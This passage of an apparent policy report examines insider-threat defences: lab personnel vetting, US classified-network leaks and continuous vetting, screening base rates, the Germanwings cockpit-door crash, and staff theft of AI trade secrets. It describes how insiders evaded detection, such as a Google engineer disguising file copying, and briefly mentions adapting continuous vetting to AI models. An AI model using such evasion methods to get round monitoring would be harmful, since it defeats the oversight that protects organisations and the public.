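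Under the proposal, however, scientists who know that an employer may read their psychiatric notes could avoid treatment or tell their therapists less, which would make the records less useful. Relying on colleagues also has limits, because they can report only what they see. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist speaking about the panel's findings, told reporters that the panel had been "very impressed" with Ivins's capacity to "wall-off" parts of himself.

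### Tier 1 and the rules in 2026

The government settled on a compromise. Both advisory bodies had suggested ranking the listed agents by danger, so that the strictest measures would apply to fewer people. Under President Obama's Executive Order 13546 of 2010, officials created a "Tier 1" for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the gravest possible consequences. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), required laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

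The employer assesses suitability, in addition to the federal check. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, each laboratory writes its own policy on what information to collect and how to judge it, and may use the criminal, work and education history already in a personnel file. An employer can therefore learn about misconduct at a previous job that was never reported to the police. The continuing assessment must include ways for staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and others. Laboratories can also use annual performance reviews and repeat checks of criminal records.

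The 2012 rule is looser than the one for American nuclear plants, which requires a psychological assessment and sets how often checks must be repeated. Under the 2012 rule, one laboratory may question former supervisors closely while another relies on a form and a reference. The rule might not have stopped Ivins, since that would have depended on his employer asking about his psychiatric history or on a colleague coming forward.

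These duties remained in force in August 2026. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* bars anyone from having access to a select agent until the government has approved them after the federal check. HHS's *FSAP Security Risk Assessments FAQs* defines "access" to include the ability to gain possession, so a laboratory has to consider maintenance workers and visitors as well as scientists. For Tier 1 agents, the eCFR also requires a security plan with procedures for assessing people's suitability before and after they have access. The official guidance now describes insiders who are coerced or manipulated as well as those with malicious aims.

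*Trimming tiers* reports that Tier 1 laboratories must also brief staff every year on insider threats, limit the number of people with access, and restrict entry outside business hours. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, the NSABB's follow-up report discussed video monitoring and a two-person rule as further options for individual laboratories, and stressed the need to measure whether such precautions work. Limits on working alone at night would have obstructed the conduct that the FBI found most suspicious in Ivins, without requiring anyone to judge his state of mind.

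## US classified networks: from Manning and Snowden to continuous vetting

US agencies have long investigated people before giving them access to classified information, but they were weak against insiders because they relied on that investigation for most of their defence. Someone who passes it receives a security clearance, usually Secret or Top Secret, and is then supposed to see only what the job requires, a rule called "need to know". After the attacks of September 2001, critics blamed agencies for hoarding information, and officials opened up the networks so that analysts could search widely. Clearances kept outsiders off the networks, but need to know often depended on the self-restraint of cleared users.

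### Three leakers and their access

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, worked from late 2009 at a base near Baghdad, where her job was to study armed groups in her brigade's area. She also had access to about 250,000 State Department cables from embassies around the world, because the department shared them on the military's Secret-level network. The first cable from her that WikiLeaks published was about Iceland, which had no bearing on her work. She copied more than 700,000 documents in all, some onto a rewritable disc labelled as music.

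Vetting had found nothing to disqualify Manning, but some of her supervisors had doubted whether she should deploy, and one wrote memos about her distress while she was in Iraq. The unit moved her out of the intelligence office only after she struck a fellow soldier in May 2010. The army learned of the leak later that month from Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had confessed to online.

Edward Snowden worked for National Security Agency (NSA) contractors in Hawaii, for much of that time as a systems administrator. Administrators have to move files and keep servers running but seldom need to read the documents on them. NSA officials told NPR in 2013 that moving sensitive documents was part of Snowden's job, so his copying did not stand out. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, a figure his supporters dispute.

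Investigators re-vetted Snowden in 2011. The Wall Street Journal reported that a later government review found their work incomplete because they had not verified his account of an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend. The NSA grew worried when he did not return from medical leave, and he chose to reveal his name publicly in June 2013.

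Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard maintained computer systems at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He had a Top Secret clearance because the systems carried Top Secret material, though his work did not require him to study it. Starting in 2022, he shared classified reports with friends on the chat service Discord, first as typed summaries and later as photographs. According to prosecutors, his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit over the same remarks. He still got the clearance, and he cited his position of trust in the government when he applied for a permit again.

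The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that colleagues had caught Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and looking up material unrelated to his job. Supervisors told him to stop, but some who knew about the incidents did not report them fully to security officials. The inspector general thought a proper report could have ended the leak several months earlier. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, a week after newspapers reported that the documents were circulating online.

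None of these employers discovered the leak through its own vetting or monitoring. Better vetting might have stopped Snowden or Teixeira, but a records check probably would have found nothing in Manning's case. All three had access to far more than they needed, and an employer can restrict access without predicting who will misuse it.

### Executive Order 13587 and what followed

President Obama responded to Manning's leak with *Executive Order 13587* (White House, 2011), on the security of classified networks. It required agencies to run programmes to detect and prevent insider threats. FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013) noted that this requirement had received little publicity at the time. A White House fact sheet describes the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) and a joint role for the Defense Department and the NSA, which were to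 write technical security policies and check whether agencies followed them.

A steering committee of senior officials set five priorities in 2012. A later memorandum, *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, lists them as removable media, anonymity on the networks, insider threat programmes, access control and auditing. Removable media came first, which is understandable after Manning copied files to a disc, and access control came fourth, although it would have kept her from reaching the Iceland cable.

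In November 2012 the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) set out what agencies' programmes had to contain. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still follows that plan: a senior official in charge, trained programme staff, awareness training for all employees, access to relevant records, monitoring of network users, and a team that brings the information together and acts on it. The team matters because different offices often hold different warning signs. In Teixeira's case, his supervisors knew about his searches and the police knew about the permit.

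Monitoring software can alert an analyst when someone searches, prints or copies files in a suspicious way. A checklist from ODNI (2021) treats monitoring at least one classified network and monitoring all of them as separate steps, and requires banners that warn users. Monitoring all networks takes time, and sites that are slow to install the software remain exposed. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its newest anti-leak software in Hawaii before Snowden arrived there.

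Even good records have limited use until someone reviews them. According to an FBI affidavit, a government agency's logs showed that Teixeira searched for the word "leak" on the day the first newspaper reports appeared. The record of this search helped build the case against him but came too late to prevent the leak.

Snowden's disclosures turned attention to system administrators. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for some of their work. In August 2013 he said the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%, mainly by automating their tasks. If each administrator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile in a given year, as in the earlier illustration, this cut would lower the yearly chance of having at least one hostile administrator from about 9.5% to about 1%.

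In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that, despite announcing a cut, the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The inspector general also found that the agency had no reliable count of how many there had been before the effort began, so it could not measure a reduction by comparing the numbers before and after.

### What periodic reinvestigations missed

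For decades agencies normally re-vetted staff with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. By 2017 a backlog had led officials to stretch the Top Secret interval to six years, according to Jones in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. For each review, the employee filled in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and other matters. Investigators then searched criminal and credit records and, for Top Secret, interviewed the employee and people who knew them. An official called an adjudicator judged the results against common guidelines and decided whether the employee could keep the clearance. Between investigations, agencies depended on employees to report their own problems and on colleagues to report what they noticed.

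Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. In 1989 he bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a salary of less than $70,000, and colleagues accepted his story that his wife's family was rich. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators did not notice until 1992 that his bank deposits followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in 1994. More frequent checks of his ordinary financial records might have found this evidence earlier.

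Robert Hanssen was more careful with money. He spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph test during that time. It identified him only after buying material about the then-unknown spy from a former Russian intelligence officer. More frequent credit checks would probably not have exposed him, but a routine audit of his searches in the FBI's case database might have.

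### How continuous vetting works

In 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its main change is to replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, provides continuous vetting to many agencies.

Continuous vetting begins when an agency enrols a cleared employee. Automated searches then compare the employee's details with public and government records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, says in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that agencies combine these records with their own information and with further checks at set times or after particular events. If the police arrest the employee for drunk driving, for example, the record produces an alert, which does not in itself change the employee's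 access. A reviewer confirms that the alert concerns the right person and finds out whether the employee has already reported the arrest. If the matter looks serious, investigators gather more information and an adjudicator decides whether the employee keeps the clearance.

Under rules announced in May 2026, contractors' cleared staff must still update their questionnaires every five years, whatever their level of clearance, as Smith (2026) reported in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform, explains in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that agencies still use some of them to resolve serious problems.

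Continuous vetting lets agencies learn sooner about facts that somebody has recorded, and Pistillo and colleagues would like to adapt it to AI models. The method would probably have worked better against Ames than against Hanssen. It does not by itself show what an employee copies from a network or posts in a private chat group. The Defense Department announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled all its cleared personnel, so by its account the system already covered Teixeira when he began to leak. Catching him required good monitoring of the network or a colleague's report.

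### Enrolment, alerts and delays in 2026

By June 2026 agencies had enrolled 78% of the people the government vets in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). GAO's *Federal Workforce* repeats the council's statement that agencies had enrolled all national security personnel, who include people with access to classified information. Most of the recent work concerned "public trust" jobs, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Defense One (2025) reported that in December 2024 only 26,540 of an estimated one million people in these jobs were enrolled, and that DCSA's director was confident of finishing by September 2025. In June 2026, 54% were enrolled.

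The number of alerts requiring review has also grown, from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to GAO testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). Part of the increase is due to higher enrollment. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 gives a rate that accounts for enrollment, about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. That is about 4.5 per 100 people a year, though some of these alerts are probably about the same person.

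The same edition reports DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour three years earlier than before in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The average wait for a periodic check is about three years under a six-year cycle and five under a ten-year one. The three-year estimate is therefore plausible, but seven years is surprisingly long unless many reinvestigations ran late or DCSA calculated the figure differently.

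Investigators are struggling to keep up with the work created by finding problems earlier. In the spring of 2026, the number of pending investigations into alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. DCSA's total backlog was 152,000 cases according to the council's supplementary figures, but the main report for the same quarter shows 121,000. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness.

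Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported a complaint made at a meeting by the defence contractor MANTECH that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts. The Department of Homeland Security told the same meeting that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, in an average of 13 days each. It had classed 92% as low risk and 2%, or about 10,000, as high risk. The department's total is far above the government-wide figure that Czyz gave for 2025, so the two almost certainly measure different things.

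The computer system meant to support all this is years late. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was supposed to replace, and the department expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Meanwhile, agencies run continuous vetting on the old systems, and the planned end of the whole reform has slipped from 2026 to September 2028.

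It is harder to establish whether the reform has made secrets safer. GAO examined 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. The share was 86% for statistics on continuous vetting. The sample does not represent every agency, but the seven are responsible for reporting on more than 90% of cleared people. Officials at ODNI, which oversees clearances, told GAO that they used the data to judge progress only on speed. They would therefore know if an investigation took 20 days too long but might not know whether investigations were identifying the people who posed a risk.

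Doubleday's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far* reports a GAO survey in which about 51% of agencies said the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff, while 45% of contractors saw no change. These answers concern hiring, and an agency may be satisfied with its checks even if they have missed a spy.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

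Rare offenders are hard to screen for, even with accurate data and a modern computer system. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The council thought real screening would probably be less accurate.

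The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before an employee fails. A low threshold catches more spies but also fails more innocent people.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 2 |
| High, to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 8 |

At the low threshold, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. The agency cannot dismiss them all, and investigating them all would occupy its security staff for a long time. At the high threshold, 41 people fail, and about one in 20 of them is a spy. But eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs, and the passed test makes them look more trustworthy.

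The reason is that innocent people outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a crowd. If *b* is the proportion of employees who are spies, *s* the proportion of spies whom the test flags and *f* the proportion of innocent people whom it flags, then the proportion of flagged people who are spies is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the low-threshold case, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, which gives a 0.5% chance that a flagged employee is a spy. To raise that chance to 50%, the test would have to flag only eight innocent people while still catching eight spies, which means cutting false alarms by a factor of about 200.

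Passing the polygraph also gives the agency hardly any more reason to trust an employee. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass at the high threshold, about one in 1,245 is. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees, and warned that too much faith in it could harm security.

The same arithmetic applies to questionnaires, personality tests and software that scores employees' behaviour. At a rate of 4.5 alerts per 100 people a year, continuous vetting would produce about 450 alerts a year in the imaginary agency. Even if each alert concerned a different person and all ten spies were flagged, about 98% of the people flagged would not be spies. But continuous vetting also covers debt, crime and drug use, which are much more common than espionage and can matter to an employer for other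 reasons. An alert about a real arrest is correct even if the person has never thought of spying, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of treachery.

### Deterrence and staged checks

Defenders of screening reply that it can prevent harm without catching anyone. People who expect a test may decide not to spy or not to apply for the job, and some confess to misconduct when they face an examiner. The National Research Council accepted that both effects could be real but found little evidence of their size. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the test. A spy who knows the figures in the table above would expect an 80% chance of passing at the high threshold, though someone still deciding whether to spy might find a 20% chance of prison too high.

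The other reply is to use a cheap check to decide who receives a more careful one, as doctors do when they follow up a screening test. Suppose the agency gives the 1,606 people who fail at the low threshold a second check that also flags 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people, and that its errors are independent of the first check's. About six spies and 256 innocent people would remain. A third such check would leave about five spies and 41 innocent people. The high-threshold test flags about the same number of innocent people but catches only two spies.

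Checking people in stages is therefore a good way to reduce false alarms, though each stage misses some spies. The calculation assumes that the three checks are independent, which is doubtful. If they all rely on the same credit report or on how calm the person seems, a spy who passes one will tend to pass the others, and an anxious innocent person may fail them all. An agency would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as bank records, network logs and an interview. It should also avoid punishing people at the first stage, when nearly everyone flagged is innocent.

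### Privacy and whistleblowing

Continuous vetting lets the government track employees' arrests and finances, and user monitoring records what they do at work. ODNI's checklist requires agencies to restrict access to monitoring results, which is sensible because the results are also a target. In 2015 two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management exposed sensitive information, including vetting files, on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz. Such files can contain details of debts, affairs, drug use and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose people to recruit or blackmail. Collecting more information to reduce insider risk can therefore increase that risk if the agency fails to protect the files.

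The system also harms people it flags by mistake or over something minor. A contract worker who cannot change jobs during a review loses opportunities even if the reviewer eventually clears them. In the GAO survey, 35% of contractors had difficulty getting information when an alert concerned one of their employees.

The effect on whistleblowers is harder to weigh, because Manning and Snowden both said they were exposing wrongdoing. The White House's 2012 memorandum treats espionage, violence and unauthorised disclosure together as insider threats, so an employee who gives a document to a journalist falls under the policy whether or not the document reveals a crime. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden had revealed, was unlawful. The House committee said that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans'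 privacy. Both points can be true, and neither settles whether he should have taken the documents.

Employees can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees. NITTF's *Maturity Framework* (2018) requires insider threat programmes to respect whistleblower protections, privacy and civil liberties. But software that detects someone collecting documents for a newspaper may also detect someone collecting them for an inspector general, and employees who know this may keep quiet, though nobody can measure how many do. An agency can reduce the problem by barring its security analysts from reading messages to the inspector general and by protecting everyone who takes concerns there. As a contractor, Snowden had weaker protection against retaliation than a government employee, and Congress extended the main safeguards to intelligence contractors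 only in 2018.

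## Airliners: the Germanwings crash and checks on aviation staff

Some defences against outsiders, such as the reinforced cockpit door on an airliner, can help an insider. A pilot is a privileged insider, and one who is alone in the cockpit can use the door to keep out everyone who might intervene.

### How the door locks

On 11 September 2001 hijackers took over the cockpits of four American airliners and flew three of them into buildings. Regulators responded by requiring stronger cockpit doors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now requires large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock and unlock from their seat. American officials accepted that a stronger door might create safety problems but thought them small compared with the risk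 of another hijacking, according to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French air accident investigators' report on the Germanwings crash.

According to the report, a crew member who wants to enter the cockpit of an Airbus A320 types a code on a keypad in the cabin, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots can see the person on a camera screen and use a switch to unlock the door. If they do nothing, it stays locked. The crew also have an emergency code in case the pilots have collapsed. It sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. A pilot who moves the switch to "lock" cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes.

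The override makes sense against hijackers, who could force a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code. But the lock responds the same way whether the person using the cockpit switch is keeping out a hijacker or the captain. The design covered an attacker in the cabin and an unconscious pilot, but not a hostile pilot alone at the controls.

### Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. Half an hour later, at 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, that he was leaving the cockpit. Within 30 seconds of the door closing, Lubitz had set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest setting available, and the aircraft began a steady descent.

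About four minutes after the captain left, the buzzer sounded in the cockpit for one second. It did not sound again, which would fit the pilot inside having used the switch to disable the keypad, although the investigators could not identify the switch on the cockpit recording. Over the next six minutes, the recorder picked up four calls from the cabin, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, knocking and finally violent blows. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, and everyone on board died.

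BEA concluded that Lubitz had planned the crash. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit, possibly as a rehearsal. Nobody noticed, because the autopilot was in a mode in which the setting did not change the flight path, and French controllers' screens did not display it.

### What the doctors and the airline knew

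Lubitz had severe depression with suicidal thoughts between August 2008 and July 2009, and interrupted his pilot training because of it. The medical centre of Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, refused to renew his medical certificate. After a psychiatrist reported that he had recovered, the centre issued a certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. Every examiner who renewed it over the next five years knew about this restriction, but the restriction did not require him to see a psychiatrist again. The examiners relied on conversation and observation, and found no cause for concern.

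The co-pilot's symptoms returned in December 2014, five months after his last examination. He saw several doctors, and on 10 March 2015 one of them referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of a possible psychosis. Two days later the same doctor gave him a certificate signing him off work for 19 days, which included the day of the crash, but Germanwings never received it. The airline knew that he had been off sick until 22 March but not why, and the pilots who flew with him reported no concerns. BEA found that neither the airline nor the authorities could have stopped him from flying on the day of the crash, because nobody had told them he was ill.

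European rules relied on pilots to report a decline in their own health between examinations. Lubitz had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, he would have lost his career and received a single insurance payment of about €59,000, with no cover for lost income. A psychosis could in any case have damaged the judgement that self-reporting depends on.

The doctors also had reasons to stay silent. In Germany, a doctor who breached a patient's confidence could be jailed for up to a year. The law allowed disclosure to avert an "imminent danger" but did not specify when a pilot's illness would qualify. According to BEA, the doctors probably assumed that a patient they had signed off work would stay at home. The doctors and Lubitz's relatives declined to be interviewed, so the psychiatrists advising the inquiry could not reach a firm diagnosis.

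### Oversight or judgement?

BEA writes that regulators had "not fully considered" a threat from inside the cockpit when they strengthened the doors. It also writes that regulators considered a terrorist attack more threatening than pilot suicide. The first statement suggests that they overlooked the threat, while the second suggests that they judged it less likely than terrorism.

Regulators had plenty of evidence that pilots sometimes crash their own aircraft. The investigators searched accident databases back to 1980 for cases in which a crew member had acted deliberately, might have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected the flight. The table lists the fatal airline crashes they found, along with Germanwings.

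| Crash | Deaths | Where the other pilot was |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | 24 | In the cockpit, pulling against the captain |
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | In the cockpit, unable to counter the captain |
| SilkAir, 1997 | 104 | Not established |
| Air Botswana, 1999 | 1 | No other pilot aboard |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | 217 | Left the cockpit, then returned and struggled for control |
| LAM Mozambique, 2013 | 33 | Locked out |
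| Germanwings, 2015 | 150 | Locked out |

Two of these cases remain in dispute. Investigators found no technical explanation for the SilkAir crash but did not prove that a pilot caused it. American investigators attributed the EgyptAir crash to the relief co-pilot's actions, while Egyptian investigators suspected a mechanical fault, as Free Press Journal's *EgyptAir And Germanwings Crashes Exposed Cockpit Risk* (2026) recounts.

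The five crashes before September 2001 killed 390 people over almost two decades, whereas the hijackers killed nearly 3,000 in one morning. Regulators could reasonably give priority to hijacking, even if they chose in a hurry. But the EgyptAir captain had got back into the cockpit less than two years before the attacks, and anyone who considered his case would have seen that the new door could have locked him out.

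Not revisiting the decision after 2013 is harder to defend. On LAM flight 470 from Maputo to Luanda that year, the co-pilot went to the toilet, and someone in the cockpit then set the autopilot three times to descend towards the ground. The recorder picked up repeated knocking and calls from people trying to get in. Preliminary findings pointed to the captain, who was alone at the controls. The crash happened 16 months before Germanwings, although the final report did not appear until March 2016.

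After the Germanwings crash, the French investigation agency, BEA, considered changes to the cockpit door. The crew could open it with a stored fingerprint, or a pilot who left the cockpit could carry a key, but hijackers could seize a pilot and use either. Designers could also move the door so that a toilet was inside the secure area and pilots never had to leave it. Passengers would lose the use of that toilet, but the change would not give hijackers a new way in. A German government task force wanted manufacturers to study such layouts for future aircraft. BEA made no recommendation on doors, because it still considered attacks from the cabin the greater threat. It thus gave a reason for leaving out the insider threat, which had previously been left out without examination.

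The cockpit lock can also protect passengers from a disturbed pilot who is outside the cockpit. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent and left the cockpit, and the first officer brought in an off-duty captain. The disturbed captain tried to enter his code, and passengers restrained him while the other two pilots landed the aircraft.

### The two-person rule

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can open the door if something goes wrong, and their presence alone might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought.

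In *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), the European Cockpit Association complained that the measures taken after the crash did not rest on a thorough threat and risk assessment, and it stressed that such crashes are rare. German unions of pilots and cabin crew suggested abolishing the minimum-occupancy rule. The rule lets another insider into the cockpit, who may have had less vetting than the pilots. The Japan Airlines, Royal Air Maroc and EgyptAir crashes suggest that even a trained pilot may be unable to stop a determined colleague, so a flight attendant might do no better.

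A simple comparison shows what the dispute depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the remaining pilot is hostile and *q* the chance that the person who comes in is hostile. Suppose that the second person would stop a fraction *s* of hostile pilots, and that a hostile second person would bring down the aircraft with probability *c*. The rule then reduces the risk of a deliberate crash if

*ps* > *qc*.

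The rule helps if attendants are no more likely than pilots to be hostile, and if a loyal attendant is more likely to stop a hostile pilot than a hostile attendant is to overcome a loyal pilot. Nobody has measured these probabilities. Flight attendants already enter cockpits for other reasons, and one spent more than three minutes in the Germanwings cockpit during the climb, so the rule mainly adds time alone with one pilot.

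In 2015 an EASA task force found no reported incident caused by having cabin crew in the cockpit, though many airlines had used the procedure for years. It recommended keeping the procedure and evaluating it after a year. After a survey, described in EASA's *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016), the agency relaxed its advice. Its new bulletin in July 2016, EASA (2016), let each airline decide whether to keep the procedure after assessing its own risks. The bulletin also advised airlines to set up support programmes and consider the psychological and security screening of their crews, according to AirlineGeeks' *EASA Releases New Advisory On Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*.

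EASA restored the original recommendation on 18 May 2026 in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), this time mainly out of concern about illness. In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight over Spain went to the toilet, and 36 seconds later his co-pilot had a seizure. *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, Centrum.cz's Czech account of the official Spanish investigation, reports that the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with 205 people aboard and no conscious pilot in the cockpit. The captain tried the ordinary door code five times before using the emergency one, and the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door before the timer ran out. A second person in the cockpit could have let the captain in within seconds.

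EASA also argues that experience in Europe and in countries that require two people in the cockpit, including the United States, China and Japan, shows no new danger greater than that of a pilot being locked out. This experience is useful evidence about everyday problems but weaker evidence about hostile attendants, who would be so rare that we would expect years without an incident even if the risk were real.

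To limit the added risk, the new bulletin says that a flight attendant who takes on the task should have more than a year's experience with the airline and training for the cockpit, and must not sit in a pilot's seat. These conditions do not include an extra background check. The bulletin is not binding, and an airline can do without the second person if it shows the regulator that other measures are equally safe.

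Having two people in the cockpit does not help if one attacks the other. In autumn 2026 authorities were investigating an allegation that a flydubai co-pilot had attacked his captain in flight, Free Press Journal reported. Israel tightened its cockpit checks after the incident, according to the German trade article *Personal & Karriere*.

### Psychological checks and medical confidentiality

Aviation medicine's "1% rule" tolerates roughly a 1% chance a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the second pilot can take over. That reasoning fails if the ill pilot deliberately crashes the aircraft or locks out the other pilot. The BEA therefore suggested a limit of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft. Among 10,000 pilots, this would mean one case a year instead of 100. The investigators admitted that the target might be unachievable.

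Specialists told the inquiry that sudden psychosis is rare and unpredictable, and that patients can hide their symptoms, so more testing would not easily detect it. Examining every pilot in depth would also produce many false alarms, as the polygraph does. The investigators preferred closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, a much smaller group that would have included Lubitz.

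EU rules adopted in 2018, which have applied since February 2021, require airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support programme. Neither measure would clearly have prevented the Germanwings crash. Lubitz passed Lufthansa's personality tests in April 2008, four months before his first depression, and the investigators found no record that he had used the support programmes already open to him.

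A more promising approach is to give pilots less reason to hide an illness. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States let some pilots fly while taking approved antidepressants under medical supervision. In the French nuclear industry, an employee found unfit for a job moves to another job on the same pay. BEA recommended that airlines reduce the financial loss to pilots who lose their licence for medical reasons, and that EASA define when pilots may fly on antidepressants.

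The investigators also asked the European Commission for clear rules requiring doctors to report patients whose illness is very likely to endanger the public, with legal protection for doctors who do so. Canada, Israel and Norway already had such a duty. A report might have stopped Lubitz, because a doctor had recognised the danger signs two weeks before the crash. But pilots who expect their doctors to report them may stop seeing doctors. BEA therefore wanted its recommendations introduced together, and warned that adopting only some could do harm. The safeguards that EASA listed in 2026 include medical certification, psychological support and blame-free reporting, but not a duty on doctors to report.

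### Mechanics, baggage handlers and cleaners

Many people other than pilots can reach aircraft on the ground. ICAO's security standards, in Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, require background checks on people before they get unescorted access to an airport's restricted areas. States must have the checks repeated but can choose how often.

EU rules adopted in 2019 are more specific. They require airport staff and aircrew to pass an "enhanced" check before they receive a pass for restricted areas. The check covers their identity, criminal records in every country where they have lived over at least the past five years, and work, education and any gaps over the same period. Unlike a "standard" check, it also draws on relevant information from intelligence services. Authorities must repeat an enhanced check at least every 12 months and a standard one at least every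 three years, unless they have a system that promptly reports new problems, much like continuous vetting in the United States. The yearly interval is far shorter than the one at American nuclear plants.

Even a yearly check would probably have missed Richard Russell, a ground worker for the regional airline Horizon Air at Seattle–Tacoma airport. On 10 August 2018 he used a towing vehicle to turn an empty 76-seat turboprop and took off, although he had no pilot's licence. He flew for more than an hour before crashing on a thinly populated island, killing only himself. The FBI found no link to terrorism. Russell had passed his background check, and his job gave him a legitimate reason to be near the aircraft. The aircraft had no ignition key. A lock on the controls, or a rule against boarding a parked aircraft alone, would have obstructed him more directly than another background check.

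## Theft, spying and tampering by staff at AI companies

An engineer who copies an AI company's designs leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice for a year. AI companies hold valuable source code, chip designs, research notes and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The best-known staff cases since 2022 concern data-centre designs, code, training runs, a chatbot's instructions and private meetings, rather than weights.

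### Copied files at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and he continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors alleged that he disguised the copying by pasting material into Apple's Notes app and converting the notes to PDFs, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

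Meanwhile a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about the offer or the company. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, they also said he had an intern scan his badge at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, so that he would appear to be at work.

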